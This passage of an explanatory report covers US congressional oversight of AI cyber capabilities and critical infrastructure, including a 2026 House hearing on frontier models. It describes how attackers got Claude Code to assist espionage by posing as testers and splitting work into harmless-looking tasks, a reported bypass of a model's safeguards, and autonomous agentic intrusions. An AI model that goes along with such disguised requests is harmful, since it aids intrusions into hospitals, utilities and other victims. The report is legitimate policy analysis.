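# US congressional oversight of AI in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure

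## How Congress oversees cybersecurity and who protects critical infrastructure

Committees of the US House and Senate oversee how federal agencies, and increasingly private companies, deal with AI systems that can break into computers or help defend them. This oversight has grown quickly since frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, became able to find and exploit software flaws on their own. The committees worry mainly about critical infrastructure, meaning the power, water, hospitals, banks and other essential services whose failure US policy treats as a national danger. Members keep asking who is accountable when an AI system causes an intrusion or misses one, and who must tell whom about it. As of early December 2026, neither question has a settled answer. Private companies own most of the machines at risk, and Congress and successive presidents have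 spread responsibility for protecting them across about a dozen federal departments and agencies.

### How a software flaw becomes an intrusion

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider make a computer do something its owner never intended. For example, a program might set aside memory for a twenty-character password but never check the length of what it receives. If an attacker sends two thousand characters, the excess spills into neighboring memory, and the computer may run it as instructions. An exploit is a way of using the flaw to break in, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists.

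Whoever finds a software flaw ordinarily reports it privately to the maker, which reproduces the fault, writes a patch, tests it and publishes it. Publishing the patch can temporarily increase the risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions, work out the flaw from the lines that changed, and exploit it at organizations that have yet to install the patch. A bank may install it overnight, but a water utility may have to wait for a planned shutdown because the same computer runs the pumps, and a very small utility may have no employee responsible for installing patches.

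Defenders therefore have to develop patches quickly and install them quickly, while an attacker can exploit a delay at either step. Frontier models help both sides find vulnerabilities and write exploits faster, which is why Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos Preview model in 2026. The models can also draft patches, but they do little to shorten a treatment plant's wait for scheduled maintenance. Some engineers would rather reduce the need for patches by building software that is secure by design, so that whole classes of vulnerability cannot arise. A programming language that checks lengths automatically would have stopped the password attack.

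The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), rewrote its patching deadlines for federal civilian agencies on June 10, 2026. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* links the change to CISA's view that AI is raising the number of known flaws and shortening the time left to fix them. The tightest deadline is three days, according to Smith (2026) in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. It applies when a flaw is on an exposed system, attackers are already exploiting it, they can automate the attack, and it gives them full control. CISA gave agencies 180 days to comply, until about December 7, 2026.

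Several AI products and techniques affect this contest. An AI agent is software in which a model plans and carries out many steps on computers with little or no human approval of each step. An autonomous intrusion occurs when an agent gets into someone else's system without permission and no person told it to break in. An AI coding tool writes or changes software on a programmer's instruction, so it can add or remove vulnerabilities. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, so its developer cannot cut off a user who misuses it. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a lagging developer cheaply copy some of a rival's abilities.

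### Who owns the infrastructure and who protects it

Shortly after the September 11 attacks, Congress defined critical infrastructure in law as any system or asset, physical or virtual, whose loss would cripple the country's security, economy or public health. Turning that definition into a list proved hard. *Critical Infrastructure* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the DHS database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. A stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, but a year later CISA told auditors that the program behind it was of little use. CISA has since taken a narrower approach, picking about 100 vital companies for talks on hardening their systems, according to *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, November 2026).

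The federal government usually relies on talks with infrastructure owners because they are private. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal plans often depend on whether companies are willing and able to pay for security and to report break-ins promptly, including those that could damage their reputation or draw regulatory scrutiny.

US policy divides infrastructure into 16 sectors and gives each a sector risk management agency, the federal department that works with that sector on its security. The assignments below come from CISA's *Sector Risk Management Agencies* and FedVTE's *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, a page from a government training course.

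| Sector risk management agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| Homeland Security with the General Services Administration | Government facilities |
| Homeland Security with Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |
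| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture with Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

Presidents created these roles by directive, and Congress wrote them into statute in the 2021 defense authorization act, according to CISA's *Section 9002(b) Report*. CISA coordinates all of them. NSM-22, a memorandum that President Biden issued in April 2024, made CISA's director the national coordinator for critical infrastructure. None of this confers power to command private operators. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA in the Driver's Seat Over Critical Infrastructure* describes the sector risk management agencies as non-regulatory and says Biden conceded in the memorandum that voluntary measures had not worked well enough. A CISA official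 told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that the agency can impose patching deadlines only on the federal civilian executive branch. CISA "strongly encouraged" everyone else to follow them.

The authority to impose requirements belongs to sector regulators, where they exist. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves mandatory security standards for the high-voltage grid, and bank supervisors examine banks. The Environmental Protection Agency regulates drinking water and is also the water sector's risk management agency. During a declared grid emergency, the Secretary of Energy can order operators to take specified measures, including after a cyber intrusion. Commercial facilities such as malls and stadiums have no comparable federal regulator for cybersecurity.

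The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests the AI models themselves, with developers taking part voluntarily. This fits the department's older role. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the Biden memorandum, Commerce leads on standards for reducing cyber risk, while the Justice Department leads criminal investigations of incidents. CAISI therefore knows the most about what a model can do but has no authority over the hospital or utility that the model might attack, and the hospital's regulator may never have seen the test results.

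Two statutes are supposed to move information between these bodies and the companies. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (called "the 2015 information-sharing law" here because it has the same initials as the agency) shields companies that share data about threats. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires CISA to issue a rule making incident reporting mandatory, which was still pending in December 2026.

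The partnership between government and industry has also been disrupted over the past two years. In March 2025 DHS ended the legal framework that let companies and officials discuss weaknesses confidentially, which drew a backlash from experts and operators, according to *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026). *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the replacement, ANCHOR-CI, came in July 2026 and has four types of councils. The government therefore lacked its standard forum for private talks with infrastructure owners for well over a year, while frontier models were becoming capable of cyberattacks. CISA was also losing staff, and it was still recovering from major workforce cuts when it published a new strategic plan in October 2026, according to *CISA promises proactive defense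 in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026). In late November the White House announced what it called a "whole-of-government" effort on critical infrastructure.

### What a committee can force

Staff calls, briefings and voluntarily provided documents make up the larger and less visible part of congressional investigations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026). A letter from a committee chair can set a deadline, but the recipient breaks no law by ignoring it. Companies usually answer anyway, since the next step may be a subpoena or a televised hearing. The joint House investigation of Chinese AI models began in April 2026 with such letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Announces Hearing on Frontier AI, Agentic AI Systems* (2026) also mentions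 a closed-door demonstration of models with their safety guardrails removed, a format that informs members but gives the public very little information.

A hearing puts answers on the record, often under oath. A House hearing needs only two members present, and a Senate hearing can go ahead with one. Witnesses may invoke the Fifth Amendment, but they have no right to cross-examine anyone or present their own evidence. Committee lawyers prefer to question people in private when they want detail. In a transcribed interview, the witness comes voluntarily and a stenographer records the answers. A deposition is similar, but the witness testifies under oath and can be compelled to appear by subpoena. Lying to investigators in either setting can be a crime. In the current Congress, every standing House committee except Rules can take depositions, but only some Senate committees can.

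A subpoena is the only oversight tool that legally requires someone to hand over documents or testify. Most House chairs can issue one alone. In the Senate, only the chairs of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee can do so without the consent of the senior minority member, so most Senate subpoenas need bipartisan agreement in practice. Willfully defying a subpoena is a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and the Congressional Research Service sees no credible threat of prosecution for an official who refuses on the sitting president's instructions. Even a conviction may not produce the documents. A civil suit can produce them if the committee can wait for the courts.

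AI companies cannot invoke executive privilege, so a subpoena is probably more effective against them than against the agencies meant to oversee them. Unfinished bills and outstanding House subpoenas, whether to companies or agencies, lapse when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027.

Staff reports can't compel action, but they can make investigators' findings public and give other committees something to build on. Individual members can also release them without a chair's approval. Committees can ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, to examine a federal program. GAO has examined how the sector risk management agencies carry out the duties Congress gave them in 2021. Some officials described new work, such as building a capability to analyze risk, and many said they had already been doing related work. These audits end in recommendations that an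 agency can decline, and they focus more on government programs than on private firms.

Congress can use appropriations acts to forbid an agency to spend on a given purpose or to attach an instruction to its funding. A provision in the DHS appropriations act for 2007 gave the department six months to issue security rules for high-risk chemical plants but exempted public water systems.

### Which committees have a claim

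House and Senate rules assign committees broad subjects rather than named agencies or laws, so several committees can have jurisdiction over the same event. The main claims to jurisdiction over AI and infrastructure security are as follows.

| Subject | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| DHS and CISA | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| Commerce's AI standards work, including CAISI | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
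| Electricity | Energy and Commerce | Energy and Natural Resources |
| Drinking water | Energy and Commerce | Environment and Public Works |
| Public health | Energy and Commerce | Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions |
| Banks | Financial Services | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs |
| Computer crime | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| Intelligence agencies | Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence | Select Committee on Intelligence |
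| Government operations generally | Oversight and Government Reform | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |

If an AI agent broke into a hospital network, four House committees would each examine part of the incident: Homeland Security would ask what CISA did, Energy and Commerce about the hospital, Science about CAISI's testing of the model, and Judiciary about the crime. The Congressional Research Service calls coordination among committees a persistent challenge and warns that agencies can play one committee against another. Any of the four chairs may be able to block a bill that touches all four subjects. A committee also cannot compel testimony on matters outside its jurisdiction. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), the Supreme Court threw out a contempt conviction on that ground because the House had authorized an inquiry into lobbying, but the committee had investigated a bookseller's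 efforts to influence the general public.

Overlapping committee jurisdictions can help, since one chair may take up a problem that another ignores. In practice, one subcommittee has done much of the oversight. Congress Docket's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection* lists ten hearings by the House Homeland Security subcommittee of that name between April 2025 and June 2026, four of them with AI in the title. The subcommittee can question CISA closely, but it has a much weaker claim to jurisdiction over CAISI or the rules for power and hospitals.

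### How a federal rule is made, and how to see one coming

Congress can use hearings and letters to press a company to act. Imposing a lasting duty on a whole industry generally takes a statute or a rule, and an agency can write a rule only where a statute gives it authority. The agency first drafts a proposal. If the draft is "significant", the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the president's budget office, reviews it. Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) lists the tests for significance, which include an expected economic effect of at least $100 million, interference with another agency's actions, and novel legal or policy issues. Almost any rule about AI agents would meet the last test.

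The agency then publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and takes public comments, usually for 30 to 90 days. It considers the comments, revises the text, sends the rule back to OIRA if it is significant, and publishes the final version. At least 30 more days normally pass before the rule takes effect. Opponents can sue, and a court can set the rule aside as arbitrary or contrary to law.

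Congress can also overturn a finished rule under the Congressional Review Act, which ACUS's *Congressional Review of Agency Rulemaking* describes. Any member may introduce a resolution of disapproval. If both chambers pass it and the president signs it, the rule is void and the agency cannot issue a substantially similar one unless a new law authorizes it. Presidents rarely sign resolutions that void their own agencies' rules, so rules are most at risk just after a new president takes office.

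Rulemaking is slow. In 2013, the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process* cited an advisory committee's estimate that a workplace safety standard takes ten years on average. Frontier AI developers now replace their models within months. A final rule also cannot include a requirement unless the proposal gave the public notice of it, so an agency that proposed a rule in 2024 would probably have to issue a new proposal to add duties specific to AI agents. An agency with "good cause" can skip the proposal stage, but courts read that exception narrowly.

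People who follow an agency look for signs of a new rule well before the Federal Register notice. Twice a year the government publishes the Unified Agenda, a list of the rules that agencies expect to work on over the next six to twelve months. An entry shows intent, but its target date is only a forecast. A draft's arrival at OIRA, which is recorded on Reginfo.gov, is better evidence because by then a text exists. Town halls and requests for comment suggest that an agency is still deciding what to do. Members of Congress can also ask an agency head at a hearing when the rule will appear. An answer such as "by spring" is not legally binding, but the committee can raise it the next time that official testifies.

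## The June 2026 House hearing on frontier models and cyberattacks

On June 4, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee questioned four witnesses about frontier models, AI agents and AI coding tools. Sandra Joyce is vice president of Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks criminal and state-backed hackers. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Jack Cable, a former CISA official, runs Corridor, which sells security for AI-written code. Matthew Guariglia is a policy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group.

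*House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) provides a transcript in which only four members ask questions: Republicans Andy Ogles (who chaired the session) and Vince Fong, and Democrats Delia Ramirez and Seth Magaziner. No federal officials or Anthropic representatives testified, although Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model came up repeatedly.

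### From AI-assisted espionage to Mythos

The subcommittee had taken up AI-assisted hacking six months earlier. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to try to break into about thirty organizations and succeeded in a few cases. The hackers pretended to be a security firm running legitimate tests and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The intrusion was not autonomous, however, because people had chosen the targets.

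On December 17, 2025, the subcommittee held a joint hearing with the committee's oversight subcommittee on the espionage campaign, quantum computing, and cloud security. The witnesses were Logan Graham of Anthropic, Royal Hansen of Google, Eddy Zervigon of the encryption company Quantum Xchange, and the security investor Michael Coates.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company wrote that the model had found thousands of serious zero-days, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model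 also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. They were meant to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before other developers built similar models.

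Ogles told the hearing that the model had gone to roughly 50 large companies. The group also included nonprofits such as the Linux Foundation. Two days before the hearing, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had announced about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. These covered power, water and healthcare, which the first group had barely represented. Each new organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access.

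Magaziner said large banks had told him they found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities with Mythos. He thought the country had been lucky that Anthropic warned people first, and asked what would stop another developer from selling such a model to the highest bidder. His question led to an exchange about whether government testing of new models should stay voluntary, as it was under an executive order President Trump signed on June 2.

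### What attackers have done with AI

Joyce had the most concrete evidence. Google had caught criminals preparing a mass attack with a zero-day exploit, and believed they had used an AI model to find the flaw and write the exploit. The May 11 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the case. The flaw was in a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool and let an intruder with a valid username and password skip the second step of a two-step login. The developer had coded an exception that contradicted the rule requiring that step. Automated scanners tend to miss such mistakes because they mostly look for crashes and mishandled input, but a language model can work out what the developer intended and spot the contradiction.

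Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the exploit script, which contained long textbook-style explanations and a made-up severity score. Google had "high confidence" in its conclusion and did not believe the criminals had used its own model, Gemini. These clues are better evidence that a model wrote the script than that a model discovered the flaw.

Sandra Joyce told the subcommittee in her written statement (*Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, 2026) that Google and the software's maker patched the flaw before mass exploitation could occur. Google had been more cautious in May, when it wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals also made errors that probably interfered with the attack. The case is good evidence that criminals can build such an exploit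 with AI, but it is weak evidence of how much harm they could do with one.

It was also the only confirmed case of its kind when Joyce testified. She inferred that governments had been doing similar research, and expected other zero-days developed with AI to be in use already. Google had seen state-backed hackers use AI, but in less dramatic ways. A suspected Chinese group had used AI agents against Asian technology firms, with software that kept a running map of the target and chose which tool to use next. A North Korean group, APT45, had sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known vulnerabilities and check that exploits for them worked.

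Joyce predicted that agents would let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and Google has since published supporting evidence. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), released on September 30, AI was measurably changing the pace at which people find and exploit vulnerabilities. The November 16 edition of the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold". Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reported that both state-backed and criminal groups were adopting systems of cooperating agents. In June Joyce had described agents that probed targets and identified weaknesses. Turning those weaknesses into working attacks, as the framework in Arghire's title reportedly did, goes further. However, the prediction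 and the evidence both come from Google, which sells products that defend against such attacks, and Joyce spent a good part of her written statement describing those products.

### How much a restricted release can achieve

Joyce warned members against focusing too much on Mythos. Criminals can get good results from an older or weaker model if they build a good harness, the software that runs a model and gives it tools. She said the criminals in the zero-day case had built their own harness and had no access to the new models everyone was discussing. Google's published account of the case does not identify the model, so outsiders cannot check this.

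Anthropic partly agrees with her. It wrote in the May 22 update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that many generally available models can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, but cannot find the most sophisticated ones or exploit them as effectively as Mythos Preview. If that is right, restricting Mythos delays the most difficult attacks but does little about the rest.

The delay may also be short. Anthropic said on June 2 that it expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. Cable told Magaziner that open-weight models were only a couple of months behind the frontier. Meserole put the gap between leading American and foreign models at four to six months, down from between 12 and 18 months, and suspected that distillation had helped narrow it.

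Anthropic ended the restriction sooner than its statements had suggested. On June 2 it wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that it knew of no other developer that did. By June 12 it had released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, to the public. That evening the government ordered Anthropic to block access to Fable 5 and the newer Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply.

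Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the order gave no details of the national security concern. The company understood that someone had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) reported that the administration first restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of government-approved organizations, then lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, 18 days after the shutdown. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also been asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model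 to vetted partners.

Magaziner had asked what could stop a reckless developer. Part of the answer is that the executive branch can use export controls to force a model offline within hours, without publishing its evidence. Anthropic objected to how the government had done this, but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. Guariglia had gone further at the hearing and opposed all government limits on releases. He had also warned that companies in good standing with the administration might get the best security tools while others went without. The June list of approved organizations closely resembled that situation, at least for a few days.

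Since October 6, Anthropic has offered its most capable models with fewer safeguards to security professionals who qualify for one of three tiers of access. The original Mythos partners are moving into a tier called Specialized Access.

### Whether Mythos was a surprise

Meserole argued that the models' hacking abilities followed a long-running trend and should not have surprised anyone. His main evidence was a forecast from early 2025 about SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. Researchers had predicted that the best scores would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos. The forecast was quite good, but SWE-bench Verified does not test hacking.

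On hacking itself, Meserole cited a series of discoveries. An AI agent found and patched a flaw in the database software SQLite in the summer of 2024, researchers at UC Berkeley found 15 zero-days in the spring of 2025, and Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 by August 2025. Anthropic then reported thousands in April 2026. These projects probably differed a lot in budget and scope, so the counts don't form a proper trend line, but the increase from about 20 to thousands in eight months suggests that progress accelerated.

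Cable pointed out that tests on the same software give mixed results. Mozilla credited Mythos with finding 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in its Firefox browser, compared with 22 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source library, reported that Mythos found only one new vulnerability. Some software may have fewer flaws left to find. Anthropic itself called the model a "leap" in April and the continuation of a long-term trend in June.

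The research group Epoch AI found a spike in 2026 in the vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Linux. It thinks easier discovery almost certainly caused some of the increase, but does not rule out other causes. The count excludes unpublished flaws, which probably include most of those Mythos has found.

Meserole wanted Congress to conclude that officials need better channels to hear from AI developers before a model release. Those developers are members of his organization, and he preferred to strengthen the voluntary channels they already use. He also counted three occasions in three or four years when something specialists had expected surprised policymakers, and he thought this would keep happening. That observation doesn't depend on his preference for voluntary channels.

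He also warned that many public tests of hacking ability are close to saturation, meaning the best models score too high for the results to distinguish them. Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that it was also the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. Such results could show a regulator that a model is dangerous, but not how much more dangerous its successor is. Researchers have since released two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic supported the development of both, and Mythos Preview scored highest on them, so officials who want an independent measure may need to build their own. The June 2 executive order called for a classified measure.

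### The 1,500 flaws and the 6%

Cable told the subcommittee that Anthropic had disclosed over 1,500 vulnerabilities found with Mythos and that only 6% had been fixed. He used the figure to argue that "we will not be able to patch our way out of these issues." The figure comes from a dashboard that Anthropic publishes. According to Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 1,596 vulnerabilities had been disclosed in 281 open-source projects as of May 22, and Anthropic knew of patches for 97 of them (6.1%).

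"Disclosed" here means that Anthropic has privately notified the software's maintainers. "Fixed" refers to the column "patched upstream", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as a patch that landed after Anthropic sent its report. It does not mean anyone has installed the patch. The figures cover only open-source software, so they leave out most of what Anthropic's partners found in their own products.

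In other ways the 6% made the situation look worse than it was. Maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many of the reports were only a few weeks old. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them. At the maintainers' request, it had sent 1,129 of its reports without checking them, and some of the flaws they described may not have been real. Maintainers seem to have dealt with the worst flaws first, since they had patched 75 of the 530 rated high or critical, about 14%.

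The newest count, from Anthropic (2026), is dated November 2.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Reports sent without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws has doubled, but the number without a known patch has roughly tripled. The figures for the two dates are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic removed duplicates and withdrawn reports from its November totals. They also include flaws found by other Claude models, so Cable's "via Mythos" was slightly too narrow. The security firm VulnCheck found several cases in Anthropic's records where a patch appeared before the report, which suggests that the maintainer or another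 researcher had found the flaw first.

Cable was right that the bottleneck is confirming and patching flaws. By November, Claude had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% of those to be real, so false alarms are not the main problem. The people who write the patches are often volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fixing their own code have moved much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities.

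Cable wanted Congress to fund a multibillion-dollar nonprofit to rewrite and maintain critical open-source software, which would remove whole classes of flaws at once. Anthropic's list of published vulnerabilities partly supports this. Many are memory errors, like the one caused by the oversized password described earlier, and a safer programming language would mostly prevent them. Others are faulty login checks or badly handled database queries, which a change of language would not fix.

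### Surveillance and the zero-days that agencies keep

Guariglia was the only witness to treat the government as part of the threat. His first concern was surveillance. Americans used to have some practical protection from it because following a person took a lot of work. An AI system can now combine location data, browsing history and social media posts to infer, for example, that someone attends a particular mosque. Officials don't need any grounds for suspicion first. Secrecy also makes the system's errors hard to discover.

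Guariglia asked Congress to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. In 2024, the House passed a bill to do this by 219 votes to 199. He also wanted a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages collected under Section 702, a foreign surveillance law that was then a week from expiring. Ogles asked whether Section 702 protects Americans from AI, and Guariglia said no. Ramirez largely agreed with Guariglia, and none of the other witnesses challenged him.

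Ramirez also asked how to keep AI defenses for infrastructure from being used for surveillance. Guariglia suggested using models built narrowly for security work. A narrower model might be less effective at defense, however, because Anthropic attributes Mythos's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning.

Guariglia was also concerned that intelligence agencies sometimes find a zero-day and keep it secret to use for spying, which leaves everyone who runs the software vulnerable, including American hospitals and utilities. He argued that AI has strengthened the case for telling the software's maker. If vulnerabilities become easy to find, several people are likely to find the same one, so a secret flaw loses its value to the agency sooner and becomes more dangerous to everyone else. He added that nothing in the June 2 executive order would stop agencies from using their early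 access to frontier models to stockpile more zero-days.

The executive branch has a procedure for these decisions, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the charter the White House published in November 2017, an agency that learns of a new, undisclosed vulnerability submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency. The secretariat notifies the other participating agencies, which include Homeland Security, Commerce, Treasury and the CIA. They weigh the flaw's value for intelligence, policing or military operations against how widely the software is used, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much damage it could do. They also consider the effects on American companies and relations with other countries.

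A review board tries to reach consensus and votes if it cannot. If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the government should notify the software's maker within seven business days where possible. If it decides to keep the flaw secret, it reconsiders every year. Agencies can leave a flaw out of the process when an agreement with a private supplier or a foreign government restricts what they may do with it.

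Under its charter, the board is expected to meet about once a month, which may be too slow if agencies begin finding flaws at a rate similar to Anthropic's. Congress sees only part of the results. A 2019 law requires an annual report to the intelligence committees, with an unclassified appendix. For fiscal year 2023, the government reported disclosing 39 vulnerabilities but did not publish the number it kept secret.

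Nobody at the hearing defended the practice of keeping software flaws secret. Guariglia raised it again in his closing remarks because it had not come up in questions, and Ogles invited him to send in further thoughts. The usual defense is that agencies need some secret flaws to spy on foreign governments and terrorists, and would lose those sources if they disclosed everything. An NSA official might also have questioned Guariglia's examples. One was EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Microsoft Windows that attackers used in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. The other was an NSA tool that Chinese hackers copied and used for years. EternalBlue had leaked, and the Chinese group appears to have copied its tool from the NSA's own version. In both cases the agency lost control of an exploit, which does not show that other people are likely to find the same flaws independently.

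Better evidence for that has appeared since the hearing. VulnCheck described a vulnerability in OpenSSL, the encryption software behind much of the web, that another security firm, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. One case does not show how often this happens, and that frequency matters a great deal for the board's decisions.

Disclosure also helps only if somebody writes a patch and people install it. Microsoft had patched the flaw behind EternalBlue two months before WannaCry, but many victims had not installed the update. Guariglia recognized this problem and asked the government to keep accurate inventories of its systems, update them promptly and retire the ones nobody maintains.

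## AI coding tools and the security of the software they write

Jack Cable proposed preventing vulnerabilities as AI coding tools generate code, instead of endlessly patching them afterward. He asked Congress to let federal agencies and their contractors write software with AI if they use guardrails that prevent common flaws. He also asked for public money to rewrite old open-source code. Andy Ogles, the subcommittee's chairman, said in an opening statement that AI was writing software faster than people could review it (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026).

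Cable had helped build CISA's secure-by-design initiative. His company, Corridor, sells the kind of guardrails Congress would be requiring. Several numbers in his testimony came from Corridor's data, and no member asked how the company had produced them.

### How a coding agent writes a flaw

A coding agent starts from a description of what the software should do, which rarely covers what the software must not allow. The agent reads the surrounding files, writes the code and runs it to see whether it works.

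Suppose a hospital asks an AI coding agent to build a page where staff can upload a compressed archive of documents, which the server unpacks into a folder. A file name in the archive can include two dots and a slash, which tell the computer to go up one folder. If the agent's code accepts every name, an attacker can upload an archive containing a file that lands outside the documents folder and overwrites part of the server's software. A check of a line or two would prevent this, but ordinary archives unpack correctly without it, so nobody notices that it is missing. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar document importer to illustrate a flaw that ordinary testing cannot catch.

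The researchers also traced one attempt in which the Chinese model Kimi K3 had to rebuild a feature that imports data files. It chose a standard file reader that executes instructions hidden in the file, which can let an attacker run code on the server. The model wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug involving corrupt archives. Its code passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose a restricted reader and passed all the tests.

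Agents do best when secure code requires only good programming practice, such as checking a length before copying data. Across six models, Wu and colleagues found that code was both working and secure on 34% of memory-safety tasks, 15% of input-checking tasks and under 1% of tasks where the software had to withhold information. Withholding the right information requires knowing who may see what, which is often not written down. In *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?*, a conference talk shortly after the hearing, Cable (2026) said Corridor's customers increasingly see this kind of mistake.

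Agents also copy flaws that are already in a project. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects, each in two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 91% of the time in the secure version and 42% in the insecure one. The average gap across five models was 35 percentage points, and warning the agents not to copy bugs narrowed it but did not close it. When asked to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the vulnerability in about 70% of cases, so even a review by the same model could catch many of these flaws.

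All of these tasks were at the sites of known vulnerabilities, where copying does the most damage. In a separate test, agents built new web applications next to unrelated insecure ones, and the share of working, secure results fell by only 3.4 percentage points.

### Why fourteen times the code matters

Cable said that coding agents write more secure code per line than humans do, but that the number of flaws grows with the volume of code. He cited GitHub's claim that developers were committing 14 times more code in 2026 than in 2025, and Google's claim that AI generates 75% of its new code. Both companies sell AI coding tools and benefit if people think the tools are widely adopted. The GitHub figure must also be a projection or a partial count, since only five months of 2026 had passed when Cable cited it.

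The table shows the effect of volume, starting from 1,000 code changes written by people. The 20% vulnerability rate for those changes is an assumption, because Cable gave no rate for humans. The 13% and the 60% reduction are Corridor's figures.

| | Changes | Share with a vulnerability | Vulnerable changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, before agents | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Agents | 14,000 | 13% | 1,820 |
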